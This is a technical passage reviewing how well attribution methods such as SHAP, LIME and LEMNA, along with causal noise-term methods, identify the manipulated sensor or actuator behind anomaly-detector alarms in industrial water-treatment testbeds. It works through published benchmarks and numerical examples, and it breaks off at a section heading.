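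They tested the four methods on attacks that a recurrent neural network had detected in SWaT. An average position of 20 percent would mean that the attacked component was, on average, a fifth of the way down the list:

| Method | All attacks: average position | All attacks: in top five | Multi-component attacks: average position | Multi-component attacks: ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization machine | 34% | 18% | 15% | 25% |
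| SHAP | 29% | 21% | 19% | 10% |
| LEMNA | 30% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| LIME | 36% | 10% | 17% | 0% |

The factorization machine did best on attacks that changed several components at once. Its average position on these was about eighth among 51 variables, compared with tenth for SHAP, which is where the researchers get their reported improvement of about 20 percent. But the detector had caught only eight such attacks, so one or two of them could change the result. Over all the attacks, SHAP had the better average position. On single-component attacks in WADI, SHAP ranked the right component first 71 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the better version of the factorization machine.

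It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from interactions. LIME, which has no pair terms, had a better average position than SHAP on the multi-component attacks. SHAP also accounts for interactions, as when it split the product term equally in the two-sensor example. But only the separate chart of pair strengths shows which pair the credit came from, since SHAP's list and the factorization machine's combined ranking both leave this out.

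The researchers illustrate the chart with attack 27, in which the attackers changed the chemical analysers AIT-402 and AIT-502. The chart shows a strong link between the two, but the ordinary weights had already put both among the three main contributors. The third was FIT-201, a flow meter two stages upstream that nobody had attacked. A pair strength is also symmetric, so it can't show whether a sensor drives an actuator or the reverse.

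### Readings the plant could never produce

LIME and the factorization machine change every input separately, so they can assign 0.3 to a valve that can only be open or closed. Marginal SHAP also creates unrealistic inputs, because it combines mismatched readings. Saliency maps and raw-error ranking avoid this problem because they use only the actual reading.

Mishra and colleagues analyse the simpler method of replacing one sensor's values with normal ones and recording how much the score falls. They prove that the method's marginal and conditional versions differ by at most $L \cdot W$, where $L$ is the steepest rate at which the detector's score changes with that sensor's value and $W$ is the distance between the two distributions of replacement values. $W$ is zero for a sensor independent of the others. Mishra and colleagues call the difference a bias of the marginal version, but this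 assumes that the conditional version is the right target, which Janzing and colleagues dispute.

Either version can mislead. Suppose two gauges, A and B, always agree in normal operation, and a third sensor, C, is unrelated to them. All three have mean 0 and variance 1, and the detector's score is $(A - B)^2 + C^2$.

| Readings (A, B, C) | What is wrong | Marginal attribution | Conditional attribution |
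|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | C | −5, −5, 3 | 0, 0, 3 |
| 4, 0, 0 | A | 15, −1, −1 | 16, 16, −1 |

In the first row, A and B agree and contribute nothing to the score of 4. Replacing A alone creates a disagreement that the plant would never produce, and the average score rises to 9, which gives A an attribution of −5. An operator who sorts attributions by absolute value would see the two healthy gauges above C. Sorting by signed value avoids the mistake here. Replacing A only with values from recordings in which B is also 2 avoids it too, and neighbour-based baselines are based on this idea.

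In the second row, the same remedy leaves A and B tied again, as at the start of this section. Normal recordings in which A reads 4 also have B at 4, so replacing B makes it agree with the false reading and removes the whole anomaly. A third gauge on the same tank again helps to identify the faulty one. With the principal-component detector and readings of 4, 0 and 0, replacing a healthy gauge leaves the other two at 4 and 0, which no normal recording matches. The nearest normal recording has every gauge at 2, and giving the healthy gauge that value lowers the score by only 2.7. Replacing the faulty gauge lowers it by 10.7.

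## How often the rankings find the attacked sensor

Small examples show how a method can give a healthy component a high score, but not how often this happens in a working plant. The attack recordings can be used to measure that, because the people who ran the attacks logged which components they changed. To test a method, one applies it to a recorded attack, ranks the components by score, and finds the rank of the manipulated variable.

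### Early tests on a few attacks

The first results looked encouraging. *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) examined ten attacks on SWaT's first stage and listed the components whose prediction errors exceeded a threshold. For eight of the attacks, the list included a component the attackers had changed. *E-SFD* (Hwang and Lee, 2021) combined SHAP with a recurrent neural network on another industrial dataset. According to Fung and colleagues, the paper checked only two attacks, and the three largest errors were enough to find the manipulated variable.

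The lists included an attacked component in eight of the ten attacks, but this is a weaker result than it sounds. Each list had up to four entries, all from the same five components. Random lists of the same lengths, drawn from those five, would have done so in 5.6 of the ten attacks on average. One of the eight successes was an attack on a level sensor, a pump and a valve at once, for which the list had the level sensor and a second pump that wasn't attacked.

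Kravchik and Shabtai write that their method lists everything an attack influences, without separating the cause from its consequences. They also doubt that anyone can do better with these recordings. A controller reads its sensors and sends its commands within milliseconds, while SWaT's log has one row per second, so an attack and the controller's response can appear in the same row and "the causality is lost". This is a problem for the first response to an attack, but it matters less further downstream, where tank levels take minutes to change.

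### A test on 156 manipulations

In 2024, Fung and colleagues published a much larger test, with five detectors and 156 manipulations from SWaT, WADI and the Tennessee Eastman simulator. Three of the detectors are neural networks, one convolutional (CNN) and two recurrent (GRU and LSTM), that predict every variable from the recent values of all of them. The other two treat each variable separately. AR, an auto-regressive model, predicts a variable from its own last ten values, and PASAD measures how far a variable's recent signal has moved from its normal pattern.

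They adapted eight attribution methods to these detectors: counterfactuals, LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, saliency maps, Integrated Gradients, expected gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the input. To compare methods across plants of different sizes, they introduced a measure called AvgRank:

$$\text{AvgRank} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r_i}{d_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the position of the manipulated variable in the ranking for manipulation $i$, and $d_i$ is the number of variables in that plant. Lower scores are better. With SWaT's 51 variables, a perfect method would score 1/51, or about 0.02, and a random order would score about 0.51 on average.

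An average position can hide a lot. A method that puts the right variable first half the time and twentieth the other half has the same AvgRank as one that alternates between tenth and eleventh place, but only the first method is of any use to an operator who checks three components. The researchers therefore also counted how often the manipulated variable came first, in the top five and in the top ten. For raw-error ranking at the moment of the alarm, the results were:

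| Detector | Manipulations detected, of 156 | Ranked first | In top five | In top ten | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |

So even with the best detector, the component with the largest error was the manipulated one in only 39 percent of the detected cases. If missed manipulations count as failures too, the figure drops to 26 percent. The wrong answers were often far off. When the CNN's first choice was wrong, the manipulated variable was on average about 30 percent of the way down the list, or around fifteenth in SWaT. The GRU had fewer first places than the CNN but a better AvgRank, because its misses were closer. (The two networks also detected different attacks, so the comparison isn't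 exact.)

AR and PASAD detected the most manipulations but were the worst at locating them. Fung and colleagues attribute this to the fact that both methods treat each variable separately, and the LIT-301 attack shows how that could happen. The false reading jumps to 1100 mm and stays there. After ten seconds, AR has ten readings of 1100 and predicts another, so the error at LIT-301 disappears. When the pump starts, AR cannot use the level reading that would explain it, so the error at the pump is large. A network that sees all the variables can at least learn that a high level normally starts the pump. AR and PASAD also had a looser alarm threshold, the 99.5th percentile of normal scores instead of the 99.95th, which accounts for part of their high detection counts.

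At the moment of the alarm, the attribution methods did worse than raw-error ranking with all three networks. Saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA had AvgRanks between 0.19 and 0.26, against 0.14 to 0.19 for raw errors. In SWaT, this puts the attacked sensor in about tenth to thirteenth place on average with the attribution methods, and seventh to tenth with raw errors. Running SHAP on the alarm also took extra computation.

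### A benchmark in which nothing reacts

This was a surprise, because the same three methods had easily beaten raw errors in a preliminary benchmark. Fung and colleagues built the benchmark to remove everything that makes a real attack messy:

1. Take a window of 50 normal readings and let the network predict the next one.
2. Treat that prediction as the true next reading, so the error is exactly zero.
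3. Shift one variable in the window by two standard deviations and predict again. Any error now comes from this one change.
4. Apply the attribution method and note the position of the shifted variable. Then repeat this for every variable.

With the CNN on SWaT, the attacked sensor's average ranking was 16.4 with raw errors, 2.6 with saliency maps, 2.6 with SHAP and 3.8 with LEMNA. Lower is better, but the paper gives no unit, so these could be positions in the list or percentages of it. Saliency maps and LEMNA beat raw errors for every network and plant, and SHAP did so everywhere except on the Tennessee Eastman process.

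Integrated Gradients, expected gradients and SmoothGrad all failed to beat the plain saliency map for any of the nine combinations of network and plant, although all three were improvements on it for images. The paper shows the three methods' scores only as bars in a chart. The researchers suspect that SmoothGrad's added noise helps with pictures but not with a plant's more precise dynamics, and that Integrated Gradients suffers because it is hard to choose a baseline. LIME did worse than SHAP and LEMNA.

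Two differences between the benchmark and a real attack probably explain the reversal. In step 3, the shifted variable's next reading does not change, so raw-error ranking can find the variable only through the network's altered predictions. In a real attack, the false value also appears in the reading that the network predicts, which can give the manipulated variable a large error from the first second. The benchmark also favors the attribution methods by giving them a window in which one variable is wrong and no others have changed, which is rare in real attacks.

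The study tested only saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA on real attacks. Its findings on Integrated Gradients therefore come entirely from artificial inputs, and there is some reason to think the method would behave differently once other components react. Communications of the ACM describes another team that ran SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients on anomalies from a physical water-treatment testbed. Integrated Gradients worked with only one of the team's two detectors, because it needs gradients.

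The comparison by Avdalović and colleagues, which reports average positions as AvgRanks, includes results for LIME on real attacks. They averaged each method's scores over the 50 time steps after the alarm. LIME never put the manipulated variable first in either SWaT or WADI. The other results depended heavily on the plant, so a success rate from one plant is evidently a poor guide to another. SHAP and LEMNA each put the right component first in only 6 percent of all detected SWaT attacks, but in about 70 percent of 14 single-component attacks in WADI. Newer methods haven't solved SWaT either. For at least ten attacks, the method that Mishra and colleagues published in 2026 had none of the attacked components in its top three.

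### When to compute the ranking

Real attacks also differ from the benchmark in their timing. In the attack on AIT-504, for example, the GRU raised its alarm more than 100 seconds after the start. (It is attack 10 in the numbering of Fung and colleagues. Other studies number the attacks differently, and for Mishra and colleagues, attack 10 is on a flow meter.) The GRU's input is a window of 50 readings, one per second, and Fung and colleagues compare three places to put that window:

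- It can end when the attack starts. The window then holds only normal readings, and no method that looks for the false value in its input can find it there.
- It can start when the attack starts. All 50 readings of AIT-504 are then false, and the rest of the plant has had less than a minute to react.
- It can end at the alarm. This is the usual practice, because the alarm is the only time the operator knows. By then many other components have drifted away from their predicted values.

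The third case is systematic, because the anomaly score averages the squared errors of all 51 variables and one wrong sensor has only a small effect on it. If AIT-504 has an error of 3 and the other variables have none, the score is 9/51, or 0.18. If 30 other components then develop errors of 1 each, the score rises to 39/51, or 0.76. With a threshold between these values, the alarm comes only because the other components have reacted, and late detections often happen this way. In this example, AIT-504 accounts for 23 percent of the final score, and a single downstream component with an error above 3 would rank above it.

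The researchers tested how much timing matters by moving the window to the start of each attack, which they could do because the datasets record it. The table gives AvgRank for the CNN, GRU and LSTM, in that order:

| Method | Window ends at the alarm | Window starts with the attack | Window starts with the attack, detector missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.187, 0.141, 0.171 | 0.164, 0.146, 0.177 | 0.334, 0.352, 0.379 |
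| Saliency map | 0.257, 0.221, 0.248 | 0.164, 0.150, 0.192 | 0.180, 0.186, 0.178 |
| SHAP | 0.224, 0.193, 0.214 | 0.167, 0.139, 0.171 | 0.172, 0.184, 0.195 |
| LEMNA | 0.246, 0.242, 0.236 | 0.112, 0.083, 0.107 | 0.106, 0.136, 0.111 |

LEMNA improved most, from about 0.24 to about 0.1, which in SWaT moves the attacked sensor from twelfth place to fifth. LEMNA is designed to give neighbouring time steps similar slopes, which may suit a window in which one sensor is wrong throughout. Fung and colleagues conclude that attribution methods outperform raw errors when the window starts with the attack. The table supports this for LEMNA, but saliency maps and SHAP did only about as well as raw errors, and slightly worse in three of the six comparisons.

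Late alarms are only half of the problem. About half of the CNN's detections came within the first 50 time steps, when the window still contained normal readings from before the attack. The CNN's AvgRanks, by the time of the alarm, were:

| Alarm, in time steps after the attack began | Manipulations | Raw error | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 49 | 52 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
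| 50 to 99 | 10 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| 100 or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

All three attribution methods did worst on early alarms, where LEMNA was close to guessing. Saliency maps and SHAP also declined from the middle row to the last, as one would expect if downstream drift takes over. Raw errors don't fit this explanation, since they did best on the latest alarms.

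One reason may be that the rows contain different attacks. When Fung and colleagues followed the same attacks over 150 time steps, raw-error ranking started out accurate and got worse, while saliency maps and LEMNA started out poor and improved. Some early alarms may also have had nothing to do with the attack, in which case no ranking could have found the manipulated variable from them. The study counts any alarm during the labelled period as a detection, so the score could already have been over the threshold if the plant was still unsettled from the previous attack.

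### Attacks that the detector missed

The last column of the table of window positions shows the results for attacks the network failed to detect. Raw-error ranking did poorly on these, as expected, because errors too small to raise an alarm are easily lost among the ordinary errors of other sensors. Surprisingly, LEMNA did about as well on missed attacks as on detected ones, and saliency maps and SHAP were only a little worse.

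A variable ranks first if it scores higher than the others, however small the scores are, so a ranking can single out a variable even when the total error is too low to trigger an alarm. The attribution methods also use the 50 readings in the window, which include the false values whether or not those values disrupt the network's predictions.

In practice, nobody computes a ranking for a missed attack without some other reason to look. In this test, the researchers knew when each missed attack began and put the window there. Engineers at a plant could do something similar after the fact. If a tank overflows on Tuesday night, they can try different windows in the stored data from around that time. Fung and colleagues recommend this kind of later investigation over relying on the ranking that comes with a live alarm.

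### On/off actuators and small manipulations

Success also depended on what the attackers changed. With the window at the start of the attack, the AvgRanks for the three networks fell within these ranges:

| Manipulated variable | Raw error | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.15–0.16 | 0.16–0.20 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Actuator with a continuous setting | 0.31–0.39 | 0.05–0.06 | 0.04–0.06 | 0.03 |
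| On/off actuator | 0.33–0.36 | 0.28–0.33 | 0.28–0.33 | 0.25–0.29 |

Raw errors work tolerably for sensors and badly for all actuators. The attribution methods are excellent for actuators with a continuous setting, such as a valve that can be 40 percent open. But most of these actuators are in the simulator, where the data are much cleaner than in a real plant, so differences between the plants may partly explain why the methods do worse for on/off actuators.

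On/off actuators were hard for every method. Fung and colleagues think the attribution methods fail on these actuators because the methods treat the two states as points on a continuous scale. A saliency map, for example, uses the slope at the current value, which describes the effect of opening a valve by another hundredth. The training data included no partly open valves, so the slope may have little to do with the effect of switching the valve.

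An on/off value is also rarely unusual in itself. If a valve is open half the time, its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so its value is always exactly one standard deviation from the mean, even during an attack, and only the timing is wrong. But if a valve is open 99 percent of the time, closing it puts its value almost ten standard deviations from the mean.

The size of a manipulation affected the rankings for every detector and method. Among the three networks, the correlation between AvgRank and the logarithm of the size ranged from −0.34 to −0.61, so the attacked sensor tended to rank nearer the top when the manipulation was larger. The smallest manipulations in SWaT are well within the normal range, so the false values look like ordinary readings. The researchers note that the methods work best on large manipulations, which an operator might well spot without them.

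### Combining the methods

Since raw errors are better for sensors and early windows, and the attribution methods for some actuators and later windows, Fung and colleagues tried adding them up. They bring the raw error $m$, the saliency score $a$ and the LEMNA score $l$ of each variable to a common scale and compute

$$\text{sensor: } m + a + l \qquad\qquad \text{actuator: } m + \beta\,(a + l)$$

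Values of β between 1.5 and 3.25 worked best in all three plants. The combination beat each of its three parts at most time steps, whether time was counted from the start of the attack or from the alarm. The researchers' best practical version uses β = 2.5 and waits 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. The wait is probably the easiest of these improvements to adopt, because it doesn't require knowing when the attack began.

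It's less clear why the weighting helps. A β of 2.5 shifts weight from raw errors to the attribution methods, but it also raises the total score of actuators relative to sensors. Some of the gain might come from moving actuators up the list. The researchers also chose β using the same attacks on which they report the result, although the agreement between three different plants makes a chance result less likely.

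None of this makes the rankings secure, as Fung and colleagues also found that capable attackers can make attributions less accurate.

### What operators would accept

The seven people in the survey by Fung and colleagues worked with systems that ranged from power transmission to ground control for unmanned vehicles, and four had used detectors based on machine learning. Three complained of false alarms that sent them on "wild goose chases". The researchers showed them a sample list for a SWaT attack and asked how useful it would be, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), if the manipulated variable were missing from such lists in a given share of attacks:

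| Components shown, of 34 | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70% missing) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of all 34, which always includes the attacked sensor, scored 2.43. The researchers say the high error rates roughly match those of raw-error ranking with the LSTM on SWaT, and the medium rates match those of the best combined method. They conclude that operators would find the combined method "moderately useful". That is generous, because only the list of 20 scored at least 3 at the medium error rates.

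The researchers also infer that operators prefer lists of 10 to 20 components, but the longer lists had lower error rates. At the same error rate, the preference mostly disappears or reverses. With 10 percent missing, lists of five components scored 4.14 and lists of twenty scored 3.14. With 20 percent missing, lists of two and ten both scored 2.86. These seven people seem to have wanted a list they could trust, preferably a short one. One of them asked for at most ten sensors "with minimal error rate", and two others said operators would be unlikely to trust a model that was often wrong.

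The same team later interviewed engineers, vendors and consultants who deal with industrial alarms. Fung, Zeng and Bauer's poster on that work, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, lists limited technical capability, regulation and low trust in the technology as the main obstacles to adoption. *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025) suggests demonstrating a model's transparency in interactive pilot projects as one remedy.

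### What counts as a correct answer

In all these tests, the correct answer is the manipulated variable, which is also the root cause. This is what an operator wants to know, but the attribution methods only divide the detector's score among the variables. A low success rate therefore means that a variable's share of the score is often a bad guide to the root cause, not that SHAP has been miscalculated.

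The scoring rule is also strict because Fung and colleagues score each manipulation separately. The 47 attacks on SWaT and WADI contain 67 manipulations, since some attacks changed several components at once. Only one component can be first in a ranking, so even a perfect method could put at most 136 of the 156 manipulations first, or 87 percent. The actual figure of 39 percent is far below this ceiling, but comparisons with studies that count any one attacked component as a success should allow for the stricter rule.

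AvgRank also doesn't measure how close a wrong answer is. In one SWaT attack, the attackers opened the inlet valve MV-101 to make the first tank overflow. *ShaTS* (2025), which adapts SHAP to time series, reports that both its method and ordinary SHAP ranked the tank's level sensor and inlet flow meter in the top two places. Both answers count as wrong because the label is MV-101, but an operator who followed either ranking would have gone to the right tank. One way to give credit for this is to rank whole stages of the plant, and both methods ranked the first stage highest. That result is useful, but it doesn't show that either method found the component, and a random guess would pick the right one of SWaT's six stages one time in six.

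Without a fixed rule for what counts as correct, almost any plausible ranking can pass. In *ASTRO*, Yar, Lail and Shah (2026) present a detector for SWaT and WADI and check its reasoning with a SHAP plot of a single attack window. SHAP gives the most weight to the attacked level sensors and the pumps connected to them, which they take as confirmation that the model "correctly localized the attack". They report no success rate for localisation. But when a level sensor is attacked, one would expect the connected pump to react. If sensor and pump both count as correct, the plot can't show whether SHAP separates a cause from its consequence.

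Most of the detectors in this section learned only from normal operation, but Yar and colleagues trained theirs on labelled attack data and took their training and test samples from the same recording. A model trained this way can learn which sensors the attackers happened to choose. SHAP might then highlight those sensors because they were informative in the training data, and the plot would be little evidence of how well the method would work for an attack on a different component.

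Some studies have no label for the attacked component and compare attribution methods with each other instead. Ratul, Serra and Cuzzocrea, in *Evaluating Attribution Methods in Machine Learning Interpretability*, applied LIME and SHAP to a classifier of power-system attacks and another of network attacks. The two methods agreed on fewer than half of the most important features, and they disagreed most on the top three. Each method also gave different explanations for similar attacks. In the power-system data, an attack and its nearest neighbour had the same top feature 39 percent of the time under SHAP and essentially never under LIME. If only one component is at fault and two methods put different features first, at least one method is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Agreement would also be weak evidence that the methods are right, because they can all share the same bias towards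 downstream variables.

The success rates from these datasets are probably higher than they would be for ordinary faults. The researchers who attacked SWaT and WADI could only change components that the plant records, so the ranking always included the attacked component. A blocked pipe or a worn bearing may have no sensor of its own, and then every component in the ranking is a symptom.

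## Tracing an anomaly through a structural causal model

None of the methods that produced the rankings in these tests had information about which variables in the plant affect which others. Without that information, the problem is unsolvable for the two-sensor reading X = 2, Y = 3, because the answer depends on which sensor affects the other. Suppose an engineer checks the pipe diagram and confirms that X causes Y. One way to use this knowledge is to keep dividing the anomaly score among the readings, but let the causal graph determine how the calculation treats missing readings. Another is to divide the blame among the noise terms of a structural causal model.

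### Putting the graph into the Shapley value

The Shapley formula needs a value $v(S)$ for every set of known readings, and the versions of SHAP differ in how they fill in the others. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, fill them in by intervening on the plant:

$$v(S) = E[s \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

Marginal SHAP fits the same formula if the intervention overwrites only the detector's inputs, so that no other variable changes. Heskes and colleagues instead intervene on the real variables, which also changes everything downstream of them.

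In the two-sensor example, forcing X to 2 pulls Y up to 2 plus noise, for an average score of 4 + 1 = 5. Forcing Y to 3 leaves X at its ordinary values, for an average score of 1 + (9 + 1) = 11. The last column gives the same calculation for the plant in which Y causes X:

| Values set from outside | Average score if X causes Y | Average score if Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| X = 2 | 5 | 10 |
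| Y = 3 | 11 | 5.5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |
| **Share of X** | −1.5 | 3.75 |
| **Share of Y** | 4.5 | −0.75 |

If X causes Y, X adds 5 − 2 = 3 when it comes first and 5 − 11 = −6 when it comes second, which averages to −1.5. Y adds 9 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, which averages to 4.5. Adding the correct graph makes the answer worse, since marginal SHAP gave X a positive share, 1 to Y's 2. Causal Shapley values respond to the causal direction, which SHAP can't, but in both plants they give the effect a larger attribution than the cause.

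The problem comes from setting the effect alone to its observed value. Under do(Y = 3), Y no longer depends on X. A high Y paired with an unrelated X breaks the relation that the detector checks, so the score jumps to 11. In the observed event, however, Y was high mostly because X was, so the calculation attributes to Y a fault that didn't happen.

Heskes and colleagues designed their values for ordinary predictions, where this problem is much less likely to arise. In their example, the season affects the temperature, and a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature alone. An autumn day and a winter day may both be 13 degrees. Marginal SHAP explains both predictions identically, while causal Shapley values give the season some credit for the temperature expected at that time of year. For a model that simply outputs Y, the reading X = 2, Y = 3 gets causal shares of 1 for X and 2 for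 Y, compared with 0 and 3 from marginal SHAP. This is reasonable because X raised Y.

The asymmetric Shapley values of Frye and others avoid forcing Y because they always add causes before their effects. With ordinary conditional averages, adding X raises the average score from 2 to 5 and adding Y leaves it at 5, so the shares are 3 and 0. Y's share is 0 because a noise value of 1 is no more than expected in normal operation.

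Heskes and colleagues show a drawback of asymmetric Shapley values with a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent switches is on. If each switch is on half the time and the output is 1, each gets a share of 1/4. If the first switch is then declared to come before the second in the causal order, although neither affects the other, the asymmetric shares become 0 and 1/2. Asymmetric values with conditional averages also can't properly handle an unrecorded common cause. If the plant's operating mode drives both flow and pressure, and a model uses only the pressure, the flow still gets credit, although changing the flow wouldn't change the pressure. Causal Shapley values give the flow no credit in that case.

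### From readings to noise terms

In the equation Y = X + N, the noise N contains everything about Y that X doesn't explain. If Y's own mechanism fails, the failure shows up in N, and if Y is only responding to X, N stays ordinary. Janzing and colleagues built their 2019 method for outliers on this property. It works as follows:

1. Using recordings of normal operation, fit an equation that predicts each variable from its direct causes.
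2. When an alarm comes, put the observed causes into each equation and subtract the prediction from the observed value. The remainder is that variable's noise. In the example, it is 2 for X, which has no causes, and 3 − 2 = 1 for Y.
3. Calculate the probability $p$ that normal noise would be at least this extreme. The conditional outlier score is $-\ln p$. For X, the probability is 4.6 percent and the score is 3.09. For Y, the probability is 31.7 percent and the score is 1.15.
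4. Pick a target variable whose abnormal value needs explaining, and score it in the same way but without regard to its causes. Y is 3 or more from its mean in 3.4 percent of normal readings, so its outlier score is 3.38.
5. Divide the target's score among the noise terms with the Shapley formula.

One could stop after step 3 and rank the variables by their conditional scores. Like raw-error ranking, this compares each reading with a prediction, but the prediction for X here never uses Y, whereas a plant detector would usually also use Y to predict X.

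Step 5 measures how much of the target's outlier score comes from each variable. The calculation holds some noise terms at their observed values, redraws the others from their normal distributions, and finds how often the target would still be as extreme as it was:

| Noise held at its observed value | Noise redrawn | Chance that Y is 3 or more from its mean | Remaining score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | X's and Y's | 3.39% | 3.38 |
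| X's | Y's | 15.87% | 1.84 |
| Y's | X's | 2.28% | 3.78 |
| X's and Y's | None | 100% | 0 |

If X's noise comes first, it lowers the remaining score from 3.38 to 1.84, a contribution of 1.54. If it comes second, it lowers the score from 3.78 to 0. Its average contribution is 2.66. Y's own noise contributes −0.40 if it comes first and 1.84 if it comes second, for an average of 0.72. X therefore accounts for 79 percent of Y's outlier score.

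If Y causes X, the natural target is X, whose outlier score is 3.09. The same calculation attributes 2.86 of that score to Y and 0.23 to X's own noise, so the method identifies the correct source in both plants.

The third row of the table shows why the method needs equations as well as a graph. It keeps Y's noise at 1 and gives the value Y would have had if X had been normal. This is a counterfactual about one particular event, and normal recordings can't always determine it, even with the right graph. Orchard and colleagues give an example in which X and N are fair coin tosses. The equations "Y equals N" and "Y is 1 when X and N differ" produce the same data on X and Y, but X influences Y only in the second.

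Using only the causal order, with X first, would avoid the counterfactual. Orchard and colleagues prove that a graph and ordinary conditional probabilities are then enough. However, this would attribute 1.54 of Y's outlier score to X and 1.84 to Y, giving the wrong variable the larger share. The shortcut is safe only if one noise term dominates in every order, and neither does for a reading this mild.

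### The same formulas applied to different inputs

Apart from its equations, this method contains little that is new. Step 5 uses the Shapley formula of SHAP, with noise terms as the players instead of readings. One can do the same with the anomaly score of the two-sensor detector. In both plants, the score is the sum of the squared noise terms, each measured in its normal standard deviations. The table gives the shares of X and Y, in that order:

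| Method | Applied to the readings | Applied to the noise terms, X causes Y | Applied to the noise terms, Y causes X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 2, 3 | 4, 1 | 0.5, 4.5 |
| Marginal SHAP | 1, 2 | 3, 0 | −0.5, 3.5 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.25, 1.75 | 3, 0 | −0.5, 3.5 |
| LIME, standardised slopes | 2, 2.83 | 4, 2 | 1.41, 4.24 |

Every method attributes the anomaly to Y in both plants when the inputs are readings, but to the right variable when the inputs are noise terms. All the causal knowledge is in the equations that convert readings into noise terms. Once those equations have been applied, the choice of formula for dividing the score makes little difference.

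Using noise terms as inputs also removes the difference between marginal and conditional SHAP. The noise terms of a structural causal model are independent, so a missing one is filled in from the same distribution whether or not the calculation conditions on the others. Any combination of noise values, put through the equations, also gives readings that the plant could in principle produce.

All of this assumes that the equations are right. The example defines them, but for a real plant someone has to supply the causal graph and fit the equations.

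### What the shares measure

The shares from step 5 divide up an event's rarity, not its size. In the 2022 version of their paper, Janzing and colleagues consider an event that requires several independent conditions at once. Suppose a tank overflows only if a level switch is stuck, which is true 0.1 percent of the time, and a backup alarm is off, which is true 10 percent of the time. The switch contributes −ln 0.001 = 6.9 and the alarm −ln 0.1 = 2.3, in either order. A common condition can't explain much of a rare event. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a sharp fall in the stock market, which can't be explained by something that happens every week.

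They also point out that this is sometimes counterintuitive. Suppose Y = 10X + N, where X and N are standard normal and both equal 2, so Y = 22. X contributed 20 of the 22, but if the outlier score is based on the probability that Y is 22 or more, X and N get equal shares of 2.12. This is because returning either one to a typical value would almost certainly bring Y below 22, even if only slightly.

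An operator would probably consider a Y of 20 the same event. With 20 as the limit, X gets 3.20 and N gets 0.56. Janzing and colleagues discuss a looser limit like this but reject it because it would add another setting to choose. They expect the effect to fade quickly as the number of variables grows.

### Tests on simulated faults

Most of the evidence on whether noise terms identify the source of a fault comes from simulation, because testing this requires systems where the source is known. In 2019, Janzing and colleagues generated 190 random causal graphs with 18 variables each. About a fifth of the equations were linear and the rest were small random neural networks. Each variable had a 15 percent chance of a fault, which shifted it by a set number of standard deviations of its own noise. At every fault strength they tried, conditional scores separated faulty variables from healthy ones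 better than each variable's distance from its mean did. In the graph they examined most closely, the advantage was already clear at two standard deviations.

In 2022, they tested the full method, including the Shapley step, on 1,000 random graphs. Every equation was linear, and the target always had at least 10 upstream variables. For each graph, they fitted the equations to 2,000 normal readings, then created 10 anomalies by setting the noise of one to five variables to between 3 and 5 standard deviations. They graded the resulting 10,000 rankings with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when the true root causes are at the top of the list in the right order.

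The noise-based ranking beat a ranking by distance from the mean at every list length from 1 to 10. Janzing and colleagues then removed 10, 20 or 40 percent of the arrows from the graph before fitting the equations. Scores dropped as they removed more arrows, but even at 40 percent the method did no worse than the distance ranking. They warn against generalising from this, because the fitted equations still had the right linear form, and they would have no reason to expect sensible results with the wrong form.

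Those tests compared the method only with distance from the mean. Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues (2024), in *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis*, compared it with LIME, expected Integrated Gradients, likelihood compensation and two others. They simulated a chain in which X₁ affects X₂ and X₂ affects Y, trained a model to predict Y, and added a large disturbance to X₁. To explain the model's error, they included it in the causal graph as a variable. In 50 trials, the noise-based shares pointed to X₁, while the other methods almost never did. Most of them pointed to X₂, because it is the only input the model needs to predict Y.

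Yokoyama and colleagues also found that the method had trouble when the disturbance was smaller than the ordinary noise, and when the faulty variable had almost no effect on the target. In one test, the noise varied between 0 and 1, and the researchers added one to three wrong arrows to the graph. Accuracy was about 66 percent for a disturbance of 0.5, 85 percent for 0.7 and 99 percent for 0.9, and the number of wrong arrows made hardly any difference. An unnecessary arrow is probably less harmful than a missing one, because the fitted equation can give it a weight close to zero.

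Small attacks are easier to find when a disturbance is measured against the noise rather than the variable's normal range. For example, a tank's level may vary by half a metre over a day but be predictable to within a millimetre from the flows in and out. A false reading that is off by a centimetre would then look like a normal level, even though the error is far larger than the usual noise.

The second failure depends on the choice of target. If the target is a pressure gauge, a fault that never affects that gauge receives no attribution, however serious it is. Using the detector's total score as the target, as Yokoyama and colleagues did with the prediction error, reduces this risk.

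### Two examples from rivers

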